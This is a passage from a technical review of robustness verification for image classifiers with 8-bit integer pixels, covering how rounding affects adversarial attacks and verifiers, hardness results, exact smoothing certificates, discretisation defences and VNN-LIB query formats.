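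These figures overstate the loss for an ordinary robustness check. Bu and colleagues ran targeted attacks wherever a tool allowed it, and a targeted attack fails if rounding moves the image out of the chosen class, even if the classifier still gets the image wrong. In a separate test on Inception v3, they ran the L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with and without a target class. After conversion, 24 per cent of the targeted attacks still worked, compared with 68 per cent of the untargeted ones.

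Carlini and Wagner counted only rounded images as successes, so the fall from 100 to 10 per cent also doesn't mean that their published results were inflated. The 10 per cent figure comes from a version that did not use their greedy search.

It is unclear how the tools rounded. The journal version describes rounding down as the default, but Bu and colleagues report a maximum error of about 0.5 grey levels for most of the attacks they examined more closely. That error fits rounding to the nearest integer, since rounding down can change a value by almost a full level. The choice can matter a great deal, as Zhu and colleagues found for Carlini and Wagner's attack. According to *Walking on the Edge*, papers that convert only the final result typically round towards zero, which for pixel values means rounding down.

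### Step size and distance past the boundary

Rounding does not affect attacks that change pixels by whole grey levels, so the basic iterative method lost no successes. The fast gradient sign method lost three, only because its budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels. When Bu and colleagues changed the budget to 76/255, it lost none.

Forcing other attacks to use steps of whole grey levels can greatly increase the number of queries they need. NES-PGD is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. With a fixed step of one grey level and a budget of ten, 73 per cent of its attacks worked after conversion to 8-bit images, up from 53 per cent with the default settings. But its success rate before conversion fell from 100 to 74 per cent, and the average number of queries per image rose from 12,500 to about 215,000.

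For attacks with fractional steps, the size of the change is a poor guide to what survives. The reported mean square errors imply a typical change of about 12 grey levels per channel value for Bandits and 10 for GenAttack, both black-box attacks. Yet Bandits lost 88 per cent of its successes and GenAttack only 9 per cent. (These conversions assume that the errors are on the 0-to-1 scale, which matches the other distances in the study.)

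How far past the decision boundary an attack ends matters more. The clearest evidence comes from Foolbox, whose version of the basic iterative method adds a binary search by default. After a successful attack, it searches the line between the original image and the adversarial one for the point where the label changes. Turning this search on, with the other settings unchanged, raised the gap from 0 to 90 per cent.

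Carlini and Wagner's attack shows the same effect in reverse. Bu and colleagues raised its confidence setting, which makes it aim for a more negative margin, from the default of zero:

| Confidence setting | Typical change in grey levels | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 100% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.62 | 100% | 99% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |

Doubling a very small change was enough to keep almost every attack working after rounding. This did not work for ZOO, which is based on the same attack but must estimate gradients. At a confidence of 15, ZOO no longer found any counterexamples, even real-valued ones.

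### Counterexamples from verifiers

Bu and colleagues also ran six verifiers, all on MNIST networks, and checked the counterexamples they produced.

| Verifier | Before conversion | After conversion | Gap | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | 90% | 90% | 0% | 20 images |
| SafeCV | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 images |
| DeepGo | 25.4% | 25.2% | 0.8% | 1,000 images made from one original |
| DeepPoly | 45% | 44% | 2.2% | Not stated |
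| Planet | 100% | 46% | 54% | 20 images |
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% | 100% | 100 images |

DLV and SafeCV lost nothing to rounding, as expected from how they choose pixel values. The Planet figure contains an error, because 46 per cent of 20 images is 9.2. If nine survived, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, because the sample is so small. Planet's paper, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), includes a case study on handwritten digits, but Bu and colleagues tested only one of its networks.

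DeepPoly computes bounds and does not search for counterexamples, so it produced none to round. For the DeepPoly row, Bu and colleagues instead compared its results at budgets of 0.3 and 76/255. The percentages are probably the shares of images without a proof, since a smaller budget should lower that share. If so, rounding the budget down gained a discrete guarantee for about one image in a hundred. This is the only row that shows how many more images a verifier could prove safe.

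None of MIPVerify's 42 counterexamples still caused a misclassification after rounding. Bu and colleagues ran the tool's introductory demonstration on 100 images. Tjeng and colleagues designed MIPVerify partly to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. If the demonstration ran in this mode, every counterexample lay on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero to within the solver's tolerance.

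Rounding down may explain why not even a few adversarial examples survived by chance. An attacker can only brighten the black background of an MNIST digit, and rounding down removes any fractional part of that brightening, so the errors always move the background towards the original. With rounding to the nearest integer, some of the errors would have helped the attack.

### What a lost counterexample leaves open

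A *spurious counterexample* is an input that the network misclassifies but classifies correctly once it is converted to a stored image. Finding one does not show that the network classifies the other stored images within the budget correctly. Suppose a one-pixel classifier has a margin of 12.3 − t at grey level t, the original grey level is 10 and the budget is 5. The nearest misclassified input is t = 12.3, which rounds to 12. The margin there is 0.3, so the classification is correct and the counterexample is spurious. But the classifier misclassifies 13, 14 and 15, which are also within the budget.

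In the one-pixel network from the earlier sections, the misclassified input nearest to a black pixel is t = 0.3. Rounding makes this input harmless too, but here no stored image fools the classifier. A test that only rounds the verifier's answer gives the same result in both cases, although the discrete guarantee holds only for the one-pixel network.

The 42 lost MIPVerify counterexamples therefore don't show how many of the 42 images have a discrete guarantee at the budget used, which could be anywhere from none to all. Bu and colleagues did not try to repair these counterexamples or search for others nearby.

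For some attacks, the greedy search usually recovered the counterexamples lost to rounding. On MNIST, only 22.89 per cent of the images made by Carlini and Wagner's attack were still misclassified after conversion to 8-bit integers. The search raised this to 99.67 per cent and increased the mean square error by less than 1 per cent, so almost every lost counterexample could be replaced by a misclassified integer image at nearly the same distance. The attack's typical change was about 17 grey levels. Rounding hardly altered the size of that change, yet it restored the correct label for most of the images.

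For four attacks on ImageNet networks, Bu and colleagues used the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down:

| Attack | Success with default conversion | Success with gradient-guided rounding |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 77% | 97% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 10% | 82% |
| DeepXplore | 28% | 37% |
| DeepFool | 23% | 36% |

This method checks only one stored image per counterexample, so its failures do not prove that the remaining images are safe. It also increased the mean square error by a factor of about 1.9 on average.

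A spurious counterexample is still useful if the verifier has proved that it is the nearest one. In the example with margin 12.3 − t, the minimum distance is 2.3 grey levels, so every stored image within two grey levels of the original is safe, and any 8-bit counterexample must be at least three grey levels away. Counting the verifier's answer as a complete failure discards this result.

### Why a complete verifier becomes incomplete

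MIPVerify and Planet are complete for real-valued inputs, but a counterexample from either may no longer fool the deployed classifier once its pixels are rounded to 8-bit integers. The user then has neither a proof of robustness nor an 8-bit counterexample, just as when an incomplete verifier returns "unknown".

To avoid returning spurious fractional inputs, the verifier would have to exclude whole regions between grey levels or treat the pixel values as integers from the start. Excluding only the spurious point and searching again isn't enough. A margin that is negative at that point is also negative throughout a small region around it, so the verifier could return another fractional input almost identical to the first. More computing time doesn't help either, since the verifier has already finished.

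The study bases its claim that these verifiers are incomplete for integer classifiers on this argument, not on the small samples in its tests. The argument does not establish how often the problem occurs.

### A search over whole grey levels

Bu and colleagues also built a black-box attack, DFA, that searches only among stored images. It needs the probability the classifier gives each class, but not gradients or knowledge of the normalisation.

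DFA starts with five random sets of integer pixel changes within an L∞ limit. For an untargeted attack, it scores each altered image by one minus the second-highest class probability, or zero if the classifier gets the image wrong. It treats the two lowest-scoring sets as good examples and the other three as bad ones.

To create a new candidate, DFA copies a good example and picks a few channel values at random. For each value, it lowers the upper limit if most of the bad examples have a larger change there, and otherwise raises the lower limit. It then draws a new integer from the narrowed range. After creating three new candidates, it keeps the best five of all the sets and repeats for up to 30,000 rounds.

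The table compares DFA with other untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using the 100 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ budget of 10 grey levels.

| Attack | Access to gradients | Success before conversion | Success as stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | Yes | 100% | 68% |
| Fast gradient sign method | Yes | 79% | 79% |
| DFA | No | 99% | 99% |
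| GenAttack | No | 100% | 93% |
| NES-PGD | No | 100% | 77% |
| Bandits | No | 100% | 12% |

DFA needed 4,746 queries per image on average, almost the same as the 4,741 that NES-PGD needed to find real-valued counterexamples. Searching over integers therefore need not require more queries. DFA also fooled the winning defence from the NIPS 2017 contest on all 100 photographs, with a budget of 32 grey levels.

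These results show that the share of an attack's successes lost in conversion to 8-bit pixels can be a misleading measure of safety. Conversion undid 88 per cent of the successes of Bandits and 32 per cent of those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the basic iterative method found an 8-bit counterexample for all 100 photographs. The robustness guarantees for real-valued and 8-bit pixels therefore both fail on every photograph, so they do not differ for this network, budget and sample.

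An undefended network is easy to fool at a budget of 10 grey levels, so this result is weak evidence about robust networks. Bu and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained network from the MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge. DFA fooled it on 21 of 200 digits (10.5 per cent), and the best published white-box attack succeeded on exactly the same ones. This suggests that restricting the attacker to stored images did not make attacks on this network less successful. However, neither attack can prove that the other 179 images are safe, so the two guarantees may still differ on some of them.

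### An experiment that would measure the difference

To measure how many images have only the discrete guarantee, researchers would need to check both guarantees on the same images, with the same network, normalisation and budget. An L∞ budget should be a whole number of grey levels so that rounding it does not add to the difference.

Suppose a complete verifier for real-valued inputs runs on 1,000 images. It proves 600 safe, finds counterexamples for 300 and runs out of time on 100. Rounding to 8-bit values invalidates 120 of the 300 counterexamples, or 40 per cent. A strong attack then finds 8-bit counterexamples for 110 of those 120 images. For the remaining ten, an exact check of all 8-bit images within the perturbation budget proves seven safe and finds counterexamples for three.

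The discrete guarantee then holds for seven images (0.7 per cent of the test set) on which the continuous one fails. This cannot be inferred from the gap of 40 per cent. The 100 images without a result should stay in a separate group, because more computing time might settle them even if the set of inputs stays the same.

In the same experiment, researchers could also round each image's minimum real-valued L∞ distance up to a whole number of grey levels and compare it with the distance to the nearest 8-bit counterexample. If the two usually agreed, a real-valued verifier would give a good estimate of the deployed classifier's robustness, but if they often differed by several grey levels, it would seriously underestimate that robustness.

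There seems to be no well-known study that runs both kinds of verifier on the same images in this way, although one may exist. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) gets exact results for discrete inputs by running the network on every possible input. Its results also include the effects of floating-point rounding, because the check can use the deployed program. But the paper recommends this method only for networks with few inputs. Changing each pixel of an MNIST digit by at most one grey level gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ stored images, which is too many to check this way, so the method cannot provide the missing comparison for images.

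## Whether a finite set of images makes proofs easier

A program can in principle check a finite set of images one at a time, which is impossible for a continuous set. But restricting pixels to whole numbers breaks up the convex sets that linear programming needs, so people who check every real-valued input tend to see the restriction as a nuisance.

### Trying every image

A 32 by 32 colour picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can change to any of 256³ − 1 = 16,777,215 other colours, so there are about 17.2 billion ways to change one pixel. A computer that classifies 100,000 pictures a second can check them all in about two days. If none of them fools the classifier, the discrete guarantee holds for an L0 budget of one pixel. The check runs the deployed program, so it doesn't require a theory of how the network works.

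Changing two pixels can produce about 1.5 × 10²⁰ images, which would take 47 million years to check. Checking every combination of small changes to all the pixels would take even longer. With an L∞ budget of one grey level, two days is enough to check every combination for 21 of the 3,072 channel values, or seven pixels, and each additional channel value triples the time.

### Why the problem stays hard

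A better search might avoid checking most of the images, but probably not in every case, because the problem is *NP-hard*. A fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows of such a method.

The standard argument starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". The argument turns this into a robustness check by using a black image with one pixel per variable and an L∞ budget of one grey level. Each pixel can then be only 0 or 1, so the 8-bit images within the budget correspond exactly to the possible choices, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

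For the clause above, the network computes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. With m clauses, let the margin be m − 0.5 minus the sum of these outputs. The margin is −0.5 if every clause holds and at least 0.5 otherwise, so an 8-bit counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for networks whose inputs are single bits.

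For this particular network, the real-valued search is much easier. If every pixel is 0.5, each clause of three variables gets an output of 1 and the margin is −0.5. A real-valued counterexample therefore always exists, and finding it takes no effort, while the search over stored images is as hard as the puzzle. (A few extra units can exclude fractional inputs, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark, so real-valued verification is NP-hard in general too.)

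### Whole-number pixels in a mixed-integer program

MIPVerify's integer variables describe ReLUs, but the same kind of program can also have integer variables for pixels. Let xᵢ be a channel value of the original image, zᵢ the value the solver may choose, and k the L∞ budget in whole grey levels. For a channel with normalisation mean μ and standard deviation σ, the extra constraints are:

- zᵢ is an integer
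- max(0, xᵢ − k) ≤ zᵢ ≤ min(255, xᵢ + k)
- rᵢ = (zᵢ/255 − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is the number the network reads

The ReLU constraints stay the same. For an L1 budget of B grey levels, the program adds a variable dᵢ for each channel value, with dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − zᵢ and dᵢ ≥ zᵢ − xᵢ, and requires the dᵢ to sum to at most B. For an L0 budget of t pixels, it adds a 0-or-1 variable cⱼ for each pixel j and requires at most t of the cⱼ to equal 1. Each channel value i of pixel j must then satisfy xᵢ − xᵢcⱼ ≤ zᵢ ≤ xᵢ + (255 − xᵢ)cⱼ.

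The one-pixel network has a margin of |t − 0.5| − 0.2. The solver first drops the integer condition and finds t = 0.5, where the margin is negative. Since 0.5 is not an integer, the solver splits the problem into t ≤ 0 and t ≥ 1. Each part contains one grey level with a margin of 0.3, so the discrete guarantee holds.

The same method can become impractical on a slightly larger network. Suppose a black image has 101 pixels, the budget is one grey level and the margin is |S − 50.5| − 0.2, where S is the sum of the pixels. S is a whole number for every stored image, so the margin is at least 0.3. But if the solver splits one pixel at a time, then after it has fixed any 50 pixels, the other 51 can still take fractional values that bring S to 50.5, so the lower bound is still −0.2. The solver must therefore fix at least 51 pixels in every branch, which creates at least 2⁵¹ parts. If it instead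 adds an integer variable for S and splits on that, it needs only two parts, S ≤ 50 and S ≥ 51.

Integer pixels also add work at the end of the search. Once the solver has fixed every ReLU, a real-valued problem with an L∞ budget is a single linear program, which is quick to solve. With integer pixels, it is an integer program, which may need many more splits. It would be sensible to run a real-valued verifier first and add the integer conditions only for images whose counterexample is no longer valid after rounding.

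### Binarised networks and SAT solvers

Finite inputs are better suited to networks that are also made of bits. In a *binarised network*, each weight is −1 or 1 (or 0, if training removes it), and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A SAT solver, a program for logic puzzles like the one above, can then treat the whole network as a set of true-or-false conditions.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a verifier of this kind, called EEV. The network first rounds each input to a multiple of a step s. If a channel can take the whole-number values from a to b, EEV represents it with b − a true-or-false variables and counts how many are true. For grey levels from 118 to 122, for example, the value is 118 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄. EEV also requires the true variables to come first, so 120 can only be represented as true, true, false, false. This leaves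 five combinations instead of 16. Each hidden unit then compares the number of true inputs with a threshold, and Jia and Rinard extended a SAT solver to handle such counts directly.

If the network rounds its input with s = 1/255, every real-valued input in an L∞ box whose bounds are whole grey levels rounds to a stored image in the same box. The network gives both the same output, so the continuous and discrete guarantees are the same.

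The table compares EEV with earlier exact results for real-valued networks of the same small architecture. The times are averages per image.

| Data set and L∞ budget | Binarised, proved robust | Time | Real-valued, proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.29% | 0.016 s | 94.33% | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.42% | 0.015 s | 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.13% | 0.027 s | 45.93% | 66 s |
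| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.93% | 0.033 s | 20.27% | 61 s |

The binarised networks are hundreds to thousands of times faster to check than real-valued networks, but fewer of their answers are robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their accuracy on unperturbed images is also lower, at 46.58 per cent compared with 61.12 per cent for the real-valued network.

The speed also depends on how the network is trained, not only on the inputs being finite. On a larger MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, the solver averaged 2,443 seconds per image, with a one-hour limit. After Jia and Rinard trained the network to keep its thresholds small, the average fell to 0.005 seconds. They also suggest a quantization step of twice the budget for robust training. Each channel then usually has only two possible values, compared with 17 for an 8-bit channel at a budget of 8/255.

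### Counting misclassified images

When the set is finite, one can also ask how many of the allowed images fool the classifier. Meng and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no check gives no information about this share.

Counting counterexamples exactly is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because any count above zero means that they do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that exact counting is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems of counting solutions that are quick to check. In the 3-SAT network above, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one misclassified image, so counting the misclassified images also counts the solutions.

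Random sampling is easier but cannot replace a proof. Suppose a program tests a million random images within one grey level of a CIFAR-10 original and finds no mistakes. The share of misclassified images is then probably below three in a million, but there are 3³⁰⁷² such images, so the number misclassified could still have 1,461 digits.

Baluta and colleagues use a SAT solver to estimate the number of misclassified inputs. Their tool, NPAQ, randomly divides these inputs into small groups of similar size, counts one group exactly and scales up. The user sets a maximum error and how often the estimate may exceed it. NPAQ finished 97.1 per cent of 1,056 problems on binarised networks within 24 hours each, but the networks had at most 200 units per layer, and the inputs were bits instead of grey levels. In one comparison, two networks trained to resist attacks were less robust than the ordinary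 one.

Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, count exactly for networks with more than one bit of precision. They compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. For one patient, they let two measurements take any of 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. One network misclassified 12 of them and the other 273, although an ordinary verifier would have called both "not robust". Over 11 such tests the order reversed, with average robust shares of 90.4 and 95.4 per cent. (Anyone could get the first result by running the networks on all 1,089 inputs, so the method becomes useful only for larger sets.)

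### Grids chosen for a proof

Some verifiers create a finite set themselves. They check points on a grid and rely on an argument that no change of label between those points goes undetected. DLV searches a region exhaustively in small steps, on the assumption that the steps are small enough to catch every change of label. DeepGame, by Wu and colleagues, replaces this assumption with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

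The verifier can choose any spacing for this grid, whereas the file format fixes the spacing of the grey levels. Suppose three channel values may each change by up to seven grey levels, and the margin changes by at most 0.2 per grey level of L∞ distance. The table shows how many points a program must check and how large the margin must be at each point.

| Grid spacing in grey levels | Points to check | Margin needed to cover all stored images | Margin needed to cover all real-valued inputs |
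|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,375 | above 0 | above 0.1 |
| 3 | 125 | above 0.2 | above 0.3 |
| 5 | 27 | above 0.4 | above 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 | above 1.4 | above 1.4 |

If grid points are five grey levels apart, for example, each channel of a stored image is at most 2 levels from the nearest grid point, while a real-valued input can be 2.5 levels away. The discrete guarantee therefore needs a slightly smaller margin. Without a Lipschitz constant, only the first row gives a proof, and only of the discrete guarantee.

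A coarser grid leaves far fewer points to check in this example, but still too many for a whole image. With a spacing of five, a CIFAR-10 image still has 3³⁰⁷² grid points. Grid methods therefore work best when only a few pixels can change. They also need a tight Lipschitz constant for the network.

### Smoothing with a fixed set of split points

The smoothing method of Levine and Feizi needs no such constant, because averaging the scores over coarse versions of the image limits how fast they can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* also describes Gaussian smoothing as imposing a Lipschitz limit that depends on the noise level and not on the network. For 8-bit images, Levine and Feizi's method computes its averages exactly, while Gaussian smoothing has to estimate them from random samples.

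On the 0-to-1 scale, a channel value xᵢ is a multiple of 1/q, with q = 255 for 8-bit images. For each channel, the method chooses a split point sᵢ halfway between two neighbouring values, from the list 1/(2q), 3/(2q), and so on up to 2λ − 1/(2q). The parameter λ controls how coarse the images are, and the list has 2λq entries, all equally likely. If λ is at least 0.5, the coarse value is

x̃ᵢ = (min(sᵢ, 1) + [xᵢ > sᵢ])/2,

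where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the midpoint of whichever part of the range contains xᵢ. In grey levels, a value of 120 with a split at 60.5 becomes 157.75, the midpoint between 60.5 and 255. With a split at 200.5, it becomes 100.25. If the split point lies above white, the coarse value is always 127.5 and contains no information about the pixel.

The proof compares two stored images that differ by dᵢ grey levels in channel i:

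1. The coarse values in channel i differ only if the split point falls between the two originals. Exactly dᵢ half-levels lie there, so the probability is at most dᵢ/(2λq).
2. The probability that the coarse images differ in any channel is at most the sum of these probabilities, D/(2λq), where D is the L1 distance in grey levels.
3. If the coarse images are identical, the network's output is identical too. Otherwise a class score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1.
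4. The average score of each class therefore changes by at most D/(2λq).

For another class to catch up, the top score can fall by half the gap between them while the other rises by half. With a score gap of g, the label is therefore safe up to an L1 distance of λg, or 255λg grey levels. If λ = 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the certified radius is 0.2, or 51 grey levels in total. An attacker could spend these on one channel or change 51 channels by one level each. (At exactly 51 the two scores could tie, so Levine and Feizi fix a tie-breaking rule in advance.)

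### From every combination to 2λq runs

If every channel had its own independent split point, an exact average would require (2λq)ⁿ runs of the network for n channel values, or 255³⁰⁷² runs for a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.5. But the second step of the proof holds even if the split points depend on each other, so the method can draw one shared number and add a fixed offset to it in each channel, wrapping around to the bottom when the result passes 2λ. For λ = 0.5, a shared value of 200.5 grey levels and an offset of 100 give a split at 300.5 − 255 = 45.5.

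Each channel's possible split points are still equally likely, but only 2λq combinations of them remain. With λ = 0.5, the program runs the network 255 times and computes the true average. The offsets matter when λ is larger, because if all channels used the same split point, that point would often lie above white and the whole coarse image would be grey.

The average can be computed exactly only because the set of grey levels is finite. If split points could be any real number, each would produce a slightly different coarse image, and no finite number of runs could cover them all.

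The same shortcut does not work with ordinary additive noise. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels and a network that outputs 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same noise to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged. Moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an L1 distance of 0.4, therefore changes the average output from 1 to 0, although the usual theorem for independent noise would limit the change to 0.4.

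The proof also holds for any function, so it covers floating-point rounding inside the network as long as the same coarse image always gets the same label. The program then only counts votes, which it can do exactly. Gaussian smoothing is more fragile because its rounding errors can produce false certificates, as Voracek and Hein (2023) show on CIFAR-10 in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Their corrected version runs at about the same speed as the original when inputs have a fixed set of values, so finiteness helps there too.

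### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than the best earlier approach for L1, uniform additive noise. The table gives the best result over all noise levels and two ways of training.

| L1 radius | In grey levels | Additive noise | Split points | Accuracy of the split-point classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 71.09% | 72.25% | 81.50% |
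| 1 | 255 | 60.36% | 63.07% | 77.85% |
| 2 | 510 | 47.08% | 51.33% | 67.98% |
| 3 | 765 | 38.55% | 42.67% | 57.16% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 27.12% | 36.46% | 54.96% |

The additive-noise results hold with 99.9 per cent probability, while the split-point results are certain. At the highest noise level, the split-point method needs about 3,090 runs of the network instead of 100,000, and takes 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44. It also did better than additive noise on 500 ImageNet images at all three noise levels tested.

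Only part of this improvement comes from exact averages. Levine and Feizi also tested independent random split points, which need sampling. On CIFAR-10 at medium noise levels, these split points did about as well as additive noise, so most of the gain came from removing the sampling error. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the coarse images, which are easier for the network to classify. Exact averages helped less on ImageNet.

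The largest radius in the table is still only a third of the usual L1 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10, which is 12. The guarantee also covers only the averaged classifier, so someone who has deployed an ordinary network would have to replace it with a slower and usually less accurate one to get the guarantee.

### Fractional norms

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) extend the method to distances between L0 and L1. For a power p between 0 and 1, they raise each channel's change to the power p, add up the results and raise the total to the power 1/p. With p = 1/2, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.1 in the sum and a change from black to white counts as 1. Many tiny changes therefore give a larger distance than one large change adding up to the same amount.

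The method also varies the distance between split points to match this measure. Closer split points are more likely to separate similar values. With the right mixture of distances, the chance of a split grows steeply for small changes and then levels off, like the power function. A mixed-integer program finds a mixture that a fixed number of runs can reproduce exactly. The experiments used up to 18,000 runs per image.

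On CIFAR-10 with p = 1/3, the method certified 20.84 per cent of images at a radius of 720, compared with 6.07 per cent for the best guarantee derived from the L1 method. A radius of 720 allows an attacker to change at most eight channel values from black to white, because nine such changes have a distance of 9³ = 729. The attacker could instead change 56 values by one grey level each. On ImageNet with p = 1/2, one classifier with an accuracy above 50 per cent certified many images at radii close to 80, which again allows eight changes from black to white.

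The approach does not extend to L2 or L∞. It needs a distance measure in which changing a pixel by a second grey level never adds more than the first did, whereas in L2 the second level raises the pixel's contribution to the squared distance from 1 to 4.

### Later L1 results

In 2023, Voracek and Hein improved L1 guarantees with formulas that use the limits on pixel values at black and white. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher numbers. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0 per cent at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 42.67 per cent for Levine and Feizi.

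These numbers are not comparable with an exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace most of the network with a linear approximation near the image, calculate how noise would affect its scores, and sample from a simplified distribution of the results. Their theory covers Gaussian noise and L2, and shows only that the simplified distribution is close to the approximated one when the scores vary little.

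The new method's own L2 results give a reason to doubt it. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 8.4 per cent of images at radius zero, while the new method certified 85.4 per cent at the same noise level. If the higher figure were correct for the smoothed classifier, ordinary sampling with 100,000 samples per image should have certified most of the same images. Levine and Feizi's results are lower, but they follow from a complete proof about the classifier that actually runs.

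### Coarser input as a defence

Rounding every image to a few levels per channel before classifying it shrinks the set of possible inputs, which could make proofs easier. *Feature Squeezing* proposed this reduction in bit depth as a defence in 2017. Such defences need little computation, work with existing networks and should erase small changes.

Thresholding works well on MNIST because most pixels are close to black or white. If the classifier turns every value below 128 into black and every other value into white, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 76 grey levels can raise a black pixel only to 76, which the classifier turns back into black.

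Photographs have many values near the thresholds, where a small change can move a pixel to the next level. The table shows the effect on a 32 by 32 colour picture whose channel values are evenly spread from 0 to 255, when the attacker has an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels.

| Levels per channel | Channel values that can cross a threshold | Size of each jump | Largest L2 change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
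| 256 | 3,072 (all, by up to 8 levels) | 1 | about 443 grey levels |
| 8 | 1,344 | 36 | about 1,336 grey levels |
| 2 | 192 | 255 | about 3,533 grey levels |

Coarser rounding leaves the attacker fewer values to change but makes each change much larger. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that even rounding schemes adapted to the data set had little resistance to strong attacks by someone who knows the defence. They conclude that such rounding is unlikely to work as a defence except on the simplest data sets.

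Early tests could easily make rounding look like a better defence than it was. Rounding gives an ordinary gradient attack no useful direction unless the attacker ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, as people do when training quantised networks. Jia and Rinard measured a similar effect in binarised networks, whose hidden units also jump between two values. When the attacks used one common approximation of the gradient, a CIFAR-10 network seemed to resist them on 22.79 per cent of the test images, but they found with an exact verifier that it was robust on only 11.13 per cent.

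## How verification queries and competitions define valid inputs

A verifier can use the fact that pixels are whole numbers only if the user's query includes that constraint. Most verifiers read the trained network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. They read the property to check from a second file in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The VNN-LIB file determines whether 120.3 is a valid pixel value, and therefore whether an image containing it can count as a counterexample.

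### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

Suppose a two-pixel image has grey levels 100 and 200, the L∞ budget is 1/255, and the network reads values from 0 to 1. There are two classes, and the first is correct. In the layout shown in *TorchVNNLIB*, a guide to loading these files, the query is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real) ; first pixel
(declare-const X_1 Real) ; second pixel
(declare-const Y_0 Real) ; score of the correct class
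(declare-const Y_1 Real) ; score of the wrong class

(assert (>= X_0 0.388235))
(assert (<= X_0 0.396079))
(assert (>= X_1 0.780392))
(assert (<= X_1 0.788236))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The text after each semicolon is a comment. The middle lines give each pixel a lower and an upper bound, and the last line requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. If the verifier proves that no input meets these conditions, the continuous guarantee holds.

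Every variable in VNN-LIB 1.0 is a real number, so a user cannot declare an integer input or choose the arithmetic in which the network runs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, place the format within the linear real arithmetic of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. Some tools keep only the bounds on each input. For example, the loader in NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, returns one list of lower bounds, one list of upper bounds and the output constraints, according to the documentation page *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*.

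The meaning of the last line depends on convention. In VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, a query describes a counterexample. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the output constraints as a safe zone that the network's outputs must stay in. Under that reading, the query above would require the wrong label for every input.

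Rounding the decimal bounds can also exclude valid pixel values. The stored value 101 is 101/255 = 0.3960784…, so the file gives the upper bound as 0.396079, rounded up. Ordinary rounding to six places would give 0.396078 and exclude grey level 101. It would also exclude 201 from the second pixel, leaving only four of the nine stored images within the budget, even though the real-valued intervals would hardly change.

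### Types in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and VNN-COMP adopted it in 2026. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar and a formal meaning. A query now declares the type and shape of each input and output. It is satisfiable if some input of the declared type makes every assertion true when the network computes its outputs. After a line with the version number, the example becomes:

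```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.388235))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.396079))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.780392))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.788236))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The type `real` allows a verifier to treat the network as an exact mathematical function. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing tools already do this, but they warn that the result may be wrong for the network as executed. If the user writes `float32` in both places, the query is about float32 inputs and the scores that the float32 network computes.

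The `float32` version is only as precise as the definition of ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write formal semantics for part of the format, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date.

### Integer inputs

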